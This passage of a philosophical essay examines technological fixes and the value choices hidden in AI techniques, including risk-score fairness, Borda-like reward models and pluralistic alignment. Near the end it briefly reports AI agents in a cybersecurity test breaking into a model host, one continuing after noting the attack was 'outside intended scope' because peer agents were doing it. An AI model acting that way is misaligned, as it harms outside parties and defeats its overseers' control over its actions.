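Weinberg's own examples have had mixed results. His plan for nuclear desalination mostly failed because of cost. Southern California's main water agency and several power companies planned a nuclear plant on an artificial island off the coast to produce 150 million gallons of fresh water a day. They gave up in 1968 after the estimated price rose by more than half. A Soviet reactor on the Caspian Sea did help supply a desert city from 1973 to 1999. Elsewhere, desalination succeeded without dedicated reactors because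 engineers learned to push seawater through fine membranes using ordinary electricity. Israel now gets most of its tap water this way.

Desalination did less for California than Weinberg had promised. A large membrane plant opened near San Diego in 2015, but its water cost more than $6 per thousand gallons, while Weinberg had hoped for less than ten cents, or about 75 cents in 2015 money. That same year, in a drought, the governor ordered towns to cut their water use by a quarter, the kind of social engineering that desalination was supposed to make unnecessary. In 2022 state regulators rejected another big plant after a long fight over its cost and the harm to sea life. By then the dispute had shifted from how to share the water to who should pay for more.

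The intra-uterine device had a worse start. India made it a main part of its family planning programme in 1965, and health workers, who had targets to meet, fitted more than 800,000 in the first year and about 900,000 in the second. Many women had little examination beforehand and nobody to go to afterwards when they bled or were in pain, and other women heard about it. By 1968–69 the yearly number had fallen below 500,000. The government turned increasingly to sterilisation, and in 1976–77, under emergency rule, officials pushed through about eight million operations, many on poor men who had little choice.

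The device did not cause that coercion, and later versions are safe and among the most effective contraceptives available. Weinberg was right that a woman with an IUD doesn't have to decide every day to use contraception, but he overlooked how much she would need a decent clinic.

Cigarette filters were probably Weinberg's worst example. According to Johnston, he thought filters were obviously better than using laws or health campaigns to make people stop smoking. But smokers who switched to low-tar filter brands tended to inhale more deeply. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of one common kind of lung cancer. Smoking in America fell by more than two-thirds, mainly through taxes, bans and the kind of persuasion that filters were meant to replace.

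Safer cars, which Weinberg admired Ralph Nader for demanding, turned out much better. American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by about three-quarters since 1966, though better roads and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed. The war that the hydrogen bomb was supposed to prevent has not happened so far, but nobody can tell how much of the peace is due to the bomb, because we can't rerun the Cold War without it.

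A record like this is not a reason to reject the next fix on principle. Sætra and Selinger call it a mistake to treat past failures as proof that future fixes must fail, when they are only evidence of how likely failure is. Sometimes the expected side effect doesn't appear. Critics of street lighting used to say that it just drove criminals round the corner. Etzioni replied in 1968, according to Newberry, that "no one knows" where they go. Guerette and Bowers (2009) later reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as lights, locks and cameras, and found that crime had moved elsewhere in about a quarter of their comparisons. About as often, crime also fell in places next to the protected area.

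Weinberg replied that social reforms go wrong even more often than technological fixes. Johnston reports that in speeches to graduating engineers, Weinberg admitted that new crop varieties had put Indian farm workers out of a job, then pointed to Marx and to the strained American constitution of the Watergate years as examples of social fixes. It is fair to judge reforms by the same standard, but the comparison supports a particular device only if someone has counted the effects of both the device and the reform, including effects on people far away.

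### Rewriting the problem to fit the fix

A fix can also appear to succeed because its sponsors have redefined the problem. Once they have built a device, they have a reason to define the problem as whatever the device can solve. Solving the redefined problem is no evidence that the original one is any smaller, and it may be very weak evidence that the device was worth having.

Morozov's main complaint was that solutionists twist a problem so much that "by the time it is 'solved', the problem becomes something else entirely." For example, sensors that can record light, noise and temperature in a bedroom turn sleep into something to optimise. The charge is usually hard to prove, because people rarely write down what they thought the problem was at each stage. The Dutch government did so for its Covid app, Coronamelder. Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*,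 used official documents, debates and press conferences to follow the app from April to December 2020.

At the beginning of April the regional health services, known as the GGD, had too few staff to keep up with telephoning infected people to find out whom they had met. The government wanted this solved before it lifted the lockdown. On 7 April it announced an app to support the contact tracers, which surprised the GGD's directors. Officials said that about 60% of the population would have to use it. Within a week 61 scholars and other experts had published an open letter asking the government to say exactly which problem it was solving and to keep open the option of having no app.

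The second phase began on 18 April with a public "appathon", a weekend when experts tested companies' prototypes. The government had asked only for apps, so nobody was there to propose hiring more tracers. A ministry representative opened the event by asking how to trace contacts better and faster. When asked what an app could do that his staff couldn't, the head of the GGD said it could warn people immediately and reach strangers, such as someone at the next table in a restaurant. Others hoped an app would show how the virus was spreading. For a few weeks, all these aims existed alongside the original one.

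Then Google and Apple decided which aims were feasible. They released the software that contact-tracing apps needed to run properly on their phones, on condition that the data stayed on each user's phone instead of going to a central database. This protected privacy and still let the app warn strangers quickly, but the app could not map the epidemic or give the tracers names to work from. From May onwards the ministry described the app as an addition to the tracers' work, and one of its requirements was that the app must not interfere with what the GGD already did. In July a panel of experts reviewing the app's ethics asked how much extra work it would create for the GGD, which it was supposed to relieve.

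On 28 May an official advisory committee objected that the ministry seemed to be working towards a particular app instead of setting out what digital support had to achieve. The committee also wanted criteria for success and failure. In June the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, answered that the purpose was to find contacts people had forgotten and warn them quickly, as if this had always been the purpose. By July the committee had adopted his description. In September de Jonge declined to name a target for how many people should use the app, and told parliament that they should "start working with it and then see what the effectiveness is".

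The app came out in October. When de Jonge reported on it in November, 22.5% of the population had downloaded it, far below the original 60%. He now used a different measure, which was that 99.8% of the people the app had warned had not yet had a call from a tracer. Officials took this as a sign that the app was faster.

That number could hardly have been low, because an automatic message will nearly always arrive before a call from an overworked tracer, who might never call at all. The number doesn't measure how many of the people warned were infected, or whether they stayed at home. Meanwhile the GGD still had too few staff, partly because of years of budget cuts. To address the original problem, the government returned in October to the idea of a second app, which would help the tracers. That app took another eight months and got little public attention, while the first had cost €23 million.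 Siffels and Sharon call a problem abandoned in this way an "orphan problem".

Revising a goal can be justified. Tracers struggled to find strangers on a train, and a government that learns this from building a prototype should use what it learned. Fast warnings can also matter. *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimated that the app used in England and Wales, which ran on the same Google and Apple software, prevented roughly 300,000 to 600,000 infections in its first three months. Sætra and Selinger add that a diagnosis that looks wrong may be an original one that critics find hard to follow.

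So the Dutch failure was in how the goal changed. Nobody announced that the app would no longer relieve the tracers or asked parliament whether the new aim was worth the money, and the government chose its measure of success after seeing the results. A sponsor can avoid these mistakes by publishing the problem and the test of success before building anything, and by saying who will handle the original problem if the aim changes.

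In September 2026, a group of winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to a similar substitution in a public declaration. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they complained that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to be a good one, because a mathematician could hardly settle a famous conjecture without understanding something new. That connection weakens when a company can produce a proof without anyone understanding it.

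The proofs are still worth having, because anyone can use the theorems and mathematicians can study the arguments. But the number of solved problems no longer measures how much people understand, so a company that wants to show it has advanced mathematics would have to find out what mathematicians learned.

### Bypassing consent and protecting the status quo

One objection is that a fix can be illegitimate, and wrong people, even when it solves the right problem. People should have a say in measures that shape their lives, but a technological fix is attractive because it works without having to persuade them. It also tends to make existing arrangements bearable for longer, which suits whoever benefits from them.

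The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the best-known illustration. He described bridges on Long Island that the planner Robert Moses had built too low for buses, so that poor New Yorkers, many of them Black, could not easily reach the beaches. No law barred them, so nobody had to defend one in public. Historians have since disputed the story, partly because the state already banned buses from those parkways. Even so, a low bridge could exclude people this way, and it would keep doing so long after voters had forgotten who ordered it. Johnston notes that Weinberg admired Winner's essays but seems to have missed this striking example of a technological fix.

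The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess was more concerned with what fixes leave unchanged. As Johnston summarises him, enthusiasm for fixes favours current ways of life and economic interests, because people decide in advance which changes are "reasonable". For example, an engineer asked to cut pollution without reducing consumption will design a filter. Naess called this approach "shallow" ecology and wanted people to consider social and cultural changes together with technical ones.

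Several of Weinberg's own positions support such critics. He recognised that experts in closed institutes could escape public debate, and proposed setting up two competing institutes as a remedy. He once observed that "nuclear energy seems to do best where the underlying political structure is elitist". The IUD, which he preferred to the pill, also moved some control from the woman to her doctor, since she could stop taking a pill on her own.

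Hight and Norbisrath reply that fixes are value neutral, and that what people blame on technology is usually a failure to think about human behaviour. Their example is London's ambulance service, which switched to computerised dispatch on 26 October 1992. Calls flooded the operators' screens, some ambulances took up to three hours to set out, and at least 20 people may have died as a result. An official inquiry found that the computers had worked as designed on the first two days, but the design assumed near-perfect information from frightened callers and busy crews, and the staff had not been involved in it. A later team began by asking dispatchers what they needed and tested prototypes with them. Its system worked, and computerised dispatch is now routine.

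This is good evidence that the idea of computerised dispatch was sound. It also supports part of the objection, since leaving people out ruined the first system. "Value neutral" seems right if it means that calling something a technological fix does not make it good or bad, but it is harder to accept if it means that a device has no tendency to serve one side. The dispatch software could serve almost everyone in London, whereas a bridge too low for buses serves people with cars.

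Fixes can also run into political opposition. American regulators required most 1974 cars to have an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. It was close to Weinberg's ideal because it didn't depend on persuading people to buckle up, and it would have saved lives. But drivers hated it, and some found that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat was enough to keep the car from starting. Before the year was out, Congress forbade regulators to require the interlock, because drivers had never been persuaded to accept it.

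Preserving the status quo is not always a fault either. Most people who buy an electric car want to go on driving, and a critic who thinks they should want less has to give them reasons. Sætra and Selinger argue that rejecting all technological fixes is incompatible with pluralism, because reasonable people disagree about what a technology will do and how to value the results. A community might consider the likely benefits and choose the fix, but for the same reason, an engineer can't assume that every community would.

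How much consent a fix needs depends on what it does to people who would refuse it. A closed streetcar door barely inconveniences a passenger, who can get off at the next stop. But a woman must be able to refuse a device inside her body and to have it taken out. If a measure works only when nobody can refuse it, its sponsors need at least the kind of public decision that a law with the same effect would need.

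### Removing the need for responsibility

The last objection applies even if everyone agrees to the fix. People learn self-control, courage and care for others by practising them. A fix that removes the difficulty, or makes the wrong choice impossible, removes that practice. A society that relied on such fixes could become safer and more comfortable while its members became worse people.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) imagines an extreme technological fix. Its citizens take soma, a drug that removes unhappiness with no hangover, and they neither rebel nor grow up. According to Johnston, Weinberg rejected soma for everyone as a fix that went too far. But it is not obvious what in his argument rules it out, since soma is cheap, works quickly and spares everyone the trouble of reforming society. Anyone who objects to it has to believe that people should want more than contentment.

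The philosopher Albert Borgmann made a milder version of the point in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). A wood stove once gave a household a place to gather and each member a job, such as cutting the logs or keeping the firebox full. Central heating supplies the warmth without the work and keeps the machinery out of sight. Borgmann thought that people lose skills and shared habits in this way without deciding to. But his example risks leaving out how unpleasant the work was and how unevenly it was shared. Somebody had to get up in the cold to light the stove, and in most homes it was probably the same woman every day. Central heating lets her sleep longer, and the family can still eat together.

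Some fixes give people more responsibility. A heroin user who no longer has to find the next dose can look after a child. Antabuse (disulfiram), one of the drugs that Etzioni and Remp studied, makes people violently ill if they drink. Patients have to decide each morning to take it, and that decision then helps them resist drinking in the evening. The drug appears to work largely because patients fear getting ill. *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner et al., 2014) found that it did better than other treatments when patients knew they were taking it, but not in blinded trials, where patients on a placebo had the same reason to be afraid.

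The hardest case is a drug meant to improve character. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that humanity urgently needs to look for one, though they did not claim that one existed. Human morality, they wrote, evolved in small groups with simple tools, and people still care mostly about those close to them. Science is now giving small groups the means to kill millions. If moral education is too slow to close that gap, people should also investigate biological ways to make themselves more altruistic and just.

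John Harris answered in 2011 with a line from Milton, whose God made human beings strong enough to stand, "though free to fall". Harris thought a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away this freedom, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. He also doubted that stronger feelings would make people act better, because people need reasoning and knowledge of the facts to work out what is right. For example, a bystander who can't bear to hurt anyone may fail to stop a murderer.

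Persson and Savulescu replied that a treatment need not compel anyone. Someone who is kind by nature is no less free than someone who is cruel, so making a person kinder wouldn't make her less free. They also imagined a "God Machine" that would monitor everyone's thoughts and intervene only when someone intended to commit a grave crime. They admitted that this would take away some freedom, but argued that freedom is only one value among several and that murder takes away all of the victim's freedom.

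Persson and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument about freedom, at least for treatments that change how people feel and leave them to decide what to do. Harris's doubt about feelings is harder to answer. Crockett and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior*, gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant. The volunteers became less willing to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several others. Someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong would call that an improvement, while someone who thinks the number of deaths is what matters would say the drug had made them worse. Before researchers could test a drug for moral enhancement, they would have to settle which view is right, which they can't do with a drug.

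A fix damages responsibility when the effort it removes was part of what people wanted. People want a boiler for its heat, so little is lost when it lights itself. But a man who owes his sister an apology still owes it if someone else writes the letter, however good, because she wants him to have thought about what he did. An AI moral adviser could raise the same problem for a person who wants to understand her own reasons.

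### Which objections defeat a fix

An objection defeats a proposed fix if it gives a reason against the fix that no change in design, timing or funding would remove. By that standard, the objection that a fix treats only symptoms is seldom fatal. It shows that the problem isn't solved and that sponsors must keep someone working on the cause. It becomes a reason to reject the fix when relieving the symptoms would predictably hide a warning that people need, and nobody has a way to preserve that warning.

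Whether side effects defeat a fix is an empirical question. They do when the total harm, wherever it occurs, is greater than the harm from the best available alternative, which may be doing nothing or a reform with side effects of its own. Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* defends focused changes in criminal justice partly because the results of systemic reform are so uncertain. Proposals to rebuild a whole institution should have to meet the same test as proposals for small changes such as street lighting.

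When sponsors have redefined the problem, the objection counts against their evidence, because success at the new task does not show that the fix has dealt with the original problem. The fix may still be useful for something, as a fast warning was in the pandemic. But if the original problem was more important and the fix has used up the money for it, that is reason enough to stop the project.

The remaining two objections can be enough to reject a fix that works perfectly. One applies when a measure imposes something serious on people who reject its purpose and gives them no way to refuse or contest it. The other applies when what people wanted included their own effort or judgement, so a device that produces the result without that contribution gives them something else. Both are common in value problems, where people don't agree on what the device is for.

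The tracking bracelets might withstand most of these objections. Thieves might not move to the next town, and the council could keep paying for youth workers and report exactly the figures it had promised. But parents who think nobody should follow their children around all day would still object if the bracelet were lighter and its battery lasted longer.

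## Finding the value choices hidden in the technique

Parents can object to a tracking bracelet because they can see what it does, but they would find it harder to object to a value choice inside a formula, especially if the engineers who picked the formula hadn't noticed the choice either. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that no large-scale technology is value-neutral, since it always makes some outcomes more likely and others less so.

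Researchers who work on the values of AI systems often leave value choices unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers and finds that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on language systems and labels the goal each one sets for a system. The most common label is "underspecified". But a system has to treat people in some particular way, even if nobody has said which way is right. Risk scores in criminal courts and the ratings used to train chatbots both show how this happens.

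### Risk scores in court

Some American judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined one such score, COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because Black and white defendants who were labeled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate.

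Both were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by simple arithmetic. The argument uses four quantities, which can be worked out separately for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
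- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk label anyway.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend despite having a low-risk label.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and *pN*(1 − FNR) of them have a high-risk label. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, and false alarms make up the rest. So there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct label. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. *N* cancels out:

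FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 60% of people labeled high-risk reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and the score misses 40% of those who reoffend (FNR = 0.4).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
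| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 120 |
| False alarms | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A person who will never commit another crime is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in Group 1 as in Group 2. Chouldechova also worked out how this affects punishment. If the label adds ten months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of four extra months in Group 1 and one in Group 2.

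Engineers could try to lower the false positive rate in Group 1 to 10%. To keep the label equally reliable, they would have to miss 85% of the people in that group who reoffend, instead of 40%. Or they might find a better score that still catches 300 of those people with only 50 false alarms. That would be progress, but a high-risk label would then be right 86% of the time in Group 1 and 60% of the time in Group 2. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same label differently.

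Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They wanted a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in either group. They also wanted people who reoffend to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and people who don't to have the same average score, *y*. The first requirement makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, the share of its members who reoffend, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. If one group's base rate is 50%, then *y* = 1 − *x*. If the other's is 20%, then *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. Both equations hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the score predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

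The conflict therefore disappears only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies to any scores, whether they come from an experienced judge or a computer.

Small differences may be tolerable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers stopped requiring exact equality and found many models that came close to it on several measures at once. This is useful when base rates are similar, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the same PPV and FNR as in the example, the false positive rates would be about 42% and 26%, and somebody would still have to decide whether that gap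 is acceptable.

Base rates can also change, because people respond to incentives. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how a classifier will treat them. In that model, a designer can sometimes equalize both the label's reliability and the error rates across groups. But if complying is generally harder for one group, the designer can do this only by giving the label different consequences for each group, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

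The base rate also involves a choice. Courts can't observe every crime, so the people who build these scores usually count new arrests, which means that even a perfect score would predict arrests rather than crimes. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that arrest records measure police activity better than they measure crime. If the police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, its residents will probably have a higher base rate even if they commit no more crimes.

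A longer list of fairness tests would not settle the matter. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have proposed more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. A person who mainly fears locking up harmless people will want equal false positive rates, while a person who wants judges to be able to rely on the label will want equal PPV. The choice also depends on how the label is used. Some federal probation officers use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and there the worse mistake may be to miss someone who needed it.

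### Training on pooled ratings

When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, they have to combine the views of people who disagree. The reward model, which learns to score answers from people's comparisons, does this automatically. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model ranks answers as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. Under this rule, each voter ranks all the options. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

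Suppose the daughter who worries about her frail father living alone asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot could advise her to leave him alone at home (A), have a carer visit him every day (B) or move him to a care home (C). A hundred people rank the answers. Sixty of them put his independence first and rank A over B over C. The other forty think he needs some help and rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Points from each of the 60 | Points from each of the 40 | Total |
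|---|---|---|---|
| A: at home alone | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| B: at home with a carer | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| C: care home | 0 | 1 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

The reward model isn't trained on these points, but it produces the same ranking. Training raises an answer's score if the model predicts fewer wins for it than it actually had, and lowers the score if the model predicts too many. Training stops when the predicted and actual totals match for every answer. If every pair has been compared equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B must have the higher score. With the usual formula, the fitted model predicts that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A single score for each answer can't reproduce all the comparisons, and the best overall fit gets this one wrong.

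B might still be the better advice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Borda rule favours compromises that no group strongly objects to over answers with narrower majority support. People who believe in majority rule would say A should win, since it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. These are old and reasonable disagreements about democracy, and a developer can take a side in them just by using the standard training formula.

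Whoever chooses which answers raters compare can also affect the outcome, even without rating anything. Nobody ranks the care home (C) first, but including it changes the winner. If developers left it out, A would beat B by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which adding several similar answers changes the result.

Raters could also manipulate the result. If the 60 who prefer A pretended that B was the worst answer, A would win with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B. The danger is probably small when raters are paid workers who don't know how the others will vote. It would matter more if a company let political campaigners rate answers about their own cause.

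The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training does follow majorities if only one person rates each pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when the score has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, training can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. So a decision about budgets or software can change which voting rule a developer is using, or even override a preference that all the raters share.

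Another difficulty is that comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention it less often. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain twenty. Mentioning it would benefit users by 3.2 units on average, but they would vote against it four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in general no method can recover these averages from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons people make. Developers could ask how strongly people feel, but that would give more influence to anyone who exaggerates. Siththaranjan and colleagues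 also acknowledge that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Developers can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the ratings preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where ratings conflict, and judged each answer by the low end of its range. With the better of two versions, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary requests fell only from 68% to 66%. But judging by the low end gives objectors something close to a veto, which is sensible when they object that an answer helps someone build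 a bomb, but much less so when they object that it mentions the Pell Grant.

Developers could also choose a voting rule openly. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows how to build other rules into training, including one based on how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. A company would still be making a value choice, but it could announce its rule and defend it.

### A fair procedure instead of a true theory

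The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that somebody has to choose which values to build into AI. In 2020 he argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than try to discover the true moral theory and build it in. Building in a moral theory, even a correct one, would impose it on people who reject it. Designers might look for common ground such as human rights, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or hold some kind of vote. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the argument in 2025, proposing that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process.

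Two children who both want the bigger slice of cake can still agree that one will cut and the other will choose. Adults also accept election results they dislike, mostly because they think the election was fair. But Großmann (2026) objects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that relying on a fair process moves the problem from finding the right values to defining what makes a process fair.

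Moving the problem is still progress if people agree more about procedures than about morality, as they often do. But in the care-home example, two respectable procedures, majority vote and Borda count, pick different winners from the same ballots. A supporter of A would be suspicious of a developer who chose the Borda count after seeing the ratings. The developer could defend the choice better if people had agreed on the rule before anyone knew which side it would help.

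They would also have to agree on who takes part. The father has more at stake than any of the hundred raters, but nobody asked him. LaCroix doubts that real institutions can be completely fair about this, because some participants always have more power, expertise and information than others. He adds that even a perfect vote would not ensure that the system does what people voted for, or that they could check whether it does.

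### Written rules and several viewpoints

AI companies have also begun to write down the values they want their models to follow, which makes those values easier to criticise. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant who serves people with very different beliefs. Under the constitution, Claude should by default offer balanced information on "genuinely contested questions" and not volunteer opinions on "hot-button issues". The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, gave similar advice under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". On most moral questions, the model was to set out the relevant arguments. But if one answer clearly violated basic human rights, as in the question of whether slavery is wrong, the model was to say so plainly.

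These documents improve on the first wave of AI ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had issued statements of principle. Almost anyone could endorse words such as "fairness" and "dignity", even people who disagreed deeply, because each could read their own view into them. Northpointe and ProPublica, for example, both wanted fair risk scores but meant different things by "fair". The newer documents describe particular situations, so a reader can tell more easily what a company has decided.

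Both companies still have to decide which questions are contested. In 1800 a developer in London or Virginia might well have counted slavery among them. Today most people eat meat from factory farms, and a minority think this is terribly wrong. Whether a chatbot treats the question as open or settled, it takes a position that some people reject. Similarly, someone who believes that abortion is murder won't consider a chatbot neutral for giving the arguments on both sides, just as most people wouldn't if it did the same for murder. Reticence may still be the best policy for a product with more than a billion users, but a company has to defend it as a policy about values.

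Pluralistic alignment tries to avoid a single answer by building systems that represent several sets of values. A chatbot might set out the range of reasonable views or adapt to the user's values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79% of the requests in one collection of ratings, more than one answer had enough support to count as acceptable to a majority. Developers who keep only the top answer discard the other acceptable ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral about values, so models should learn what each user wants.

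That works well for tone or length, where one person's choice doesn't harm anyone else. But even if the father and daughter each had a chatbot that shared their values perfectly, he could still live in only one place, at home or in a care home. A town deciding whether to open a hostel also has to make one choice for everyone. Many of the hardest value problems arise because people have to share an outcome, and personal answers don't settle what it should be.

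*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) makes a harsher criticism through satire. It describes a company whose AI chooses people, mostly the elderly, to turn into food. After critics complain, the company adjusts the system to the values of 32 communities and reports that the system now kills women, immigrants and dissidents at almost exactly the rate each community prefers. The satire is unfair to most work on pluralistic alignment, which isn't intended for killing people. Still, a system can match a community's values very closely even when nobody should have built it.

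### Is alignment itself a technological fix?

Some critics make this complaint about alignment in general. LaCroix argues that separating how to give AI values from which values to give it hides other sources of failure. Both questions concern a system's objectives. Drawing on economists' work on what can go wrong when one person acts for another, he says that a system can also fail because of who has information about it or whose interests count.

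Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients a specialist sees first. Doctors and patients agree that the sickest should go first, and engineers build exactly that into the system. Patients could still have no way to find out why they are waiting or to challenge a mistake. The hospital might also keep the system because it saves money, even if patients would rather have another specialist. Both problems can arise even when people choose the right values and engineers encode them correctly.

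LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, which institutions have to manage for as long as people use a system. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 articles and reaches a similar view, defining value alignment as an ongoing process. Großmann criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, for wanting to halt AI development until someone has "solved" alignment. He thinks nobody can solve it once and for all, partly because AI systems may change the values people judge them by.

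Großmann adds that systems that are each well aligned can do harm together. A thousand assistants might each book three doctor's appointments for their owners, just in case. Each owner would be pleased with their own assistant, but together the extra bookings would make appointments impossible to get. As with the herdsmen on Hardin's pasture, the remedy would be a rule, in this case about bookings.

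*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that aligning AI with human values means "first aligning our economic system with these values". Otherwise, companies will train AI to pursue endless growth. If this is right, work on training methods doesn't address the underlying cause. But that work shouldn't wait for economic reform, because companies will release many more models before anyone reforms the world economy, and those models can be more or less dangerous.

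Much of alignment is also a means problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was "outside intended scope" and carried on because its peers were doing it. People with different moral views can agree that this should not happen, and better training or monitoring could make it rarer. Großmann himself calls alignment an important form of risk control.

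Alignment research can be technical without being a technological fix in the bad sense. The charge is fair when a company offers a well-trained model as a reason not to decide who may use it, who can challenge it or who pays for its mistakes. A possible example comes from Smart and colleagues, who report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company described its training method as aligned with values, although nobody independent had evaluated it. A careful buyer would have asked which values the company meant and how anyone could tell whether the method was aligned with them.

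### Questions that reveal a hidden choice

One way to find a value choice in a technique is to replace part of the technique with a reasonable alternative and see who gains or loses. In the care-home example, replacing the Borda count with a majority vote changes the advice, and in Broward County, a different test of fairness changes whether COMPAS passes. People who are considering a system can look for such choices by asking:

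1. What does the system actually measure, and what is that a proxy for?
2. Whose judgements went into it, and which of the people it affects had no say?
3. When those people disagreed, what rule combined their views, and would another common rule have given a different result?
4. Which mistakes does it make equally often for different groups, which does it not, and what happens to someone who suffers one?
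5. Which moral questions does it treat as settled, and who decided that?
6. Who can inspect the system, challenge its decisions or have it switched off?

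## Reading the evidence on AI systems used for social and moral problems

Researchers have tested AI systems as companions for lonely people, mediators in political disputes and advisers on moral questions. A system's apparent success depends heavily on what the researchers measured, whom they compared its users with and how long they waited before measuring.

### Companions for lonely people

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, such as Replika and many of the characters on Character.AI. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best evidence in their favour. In one experiment, online volunteers spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after.

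| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

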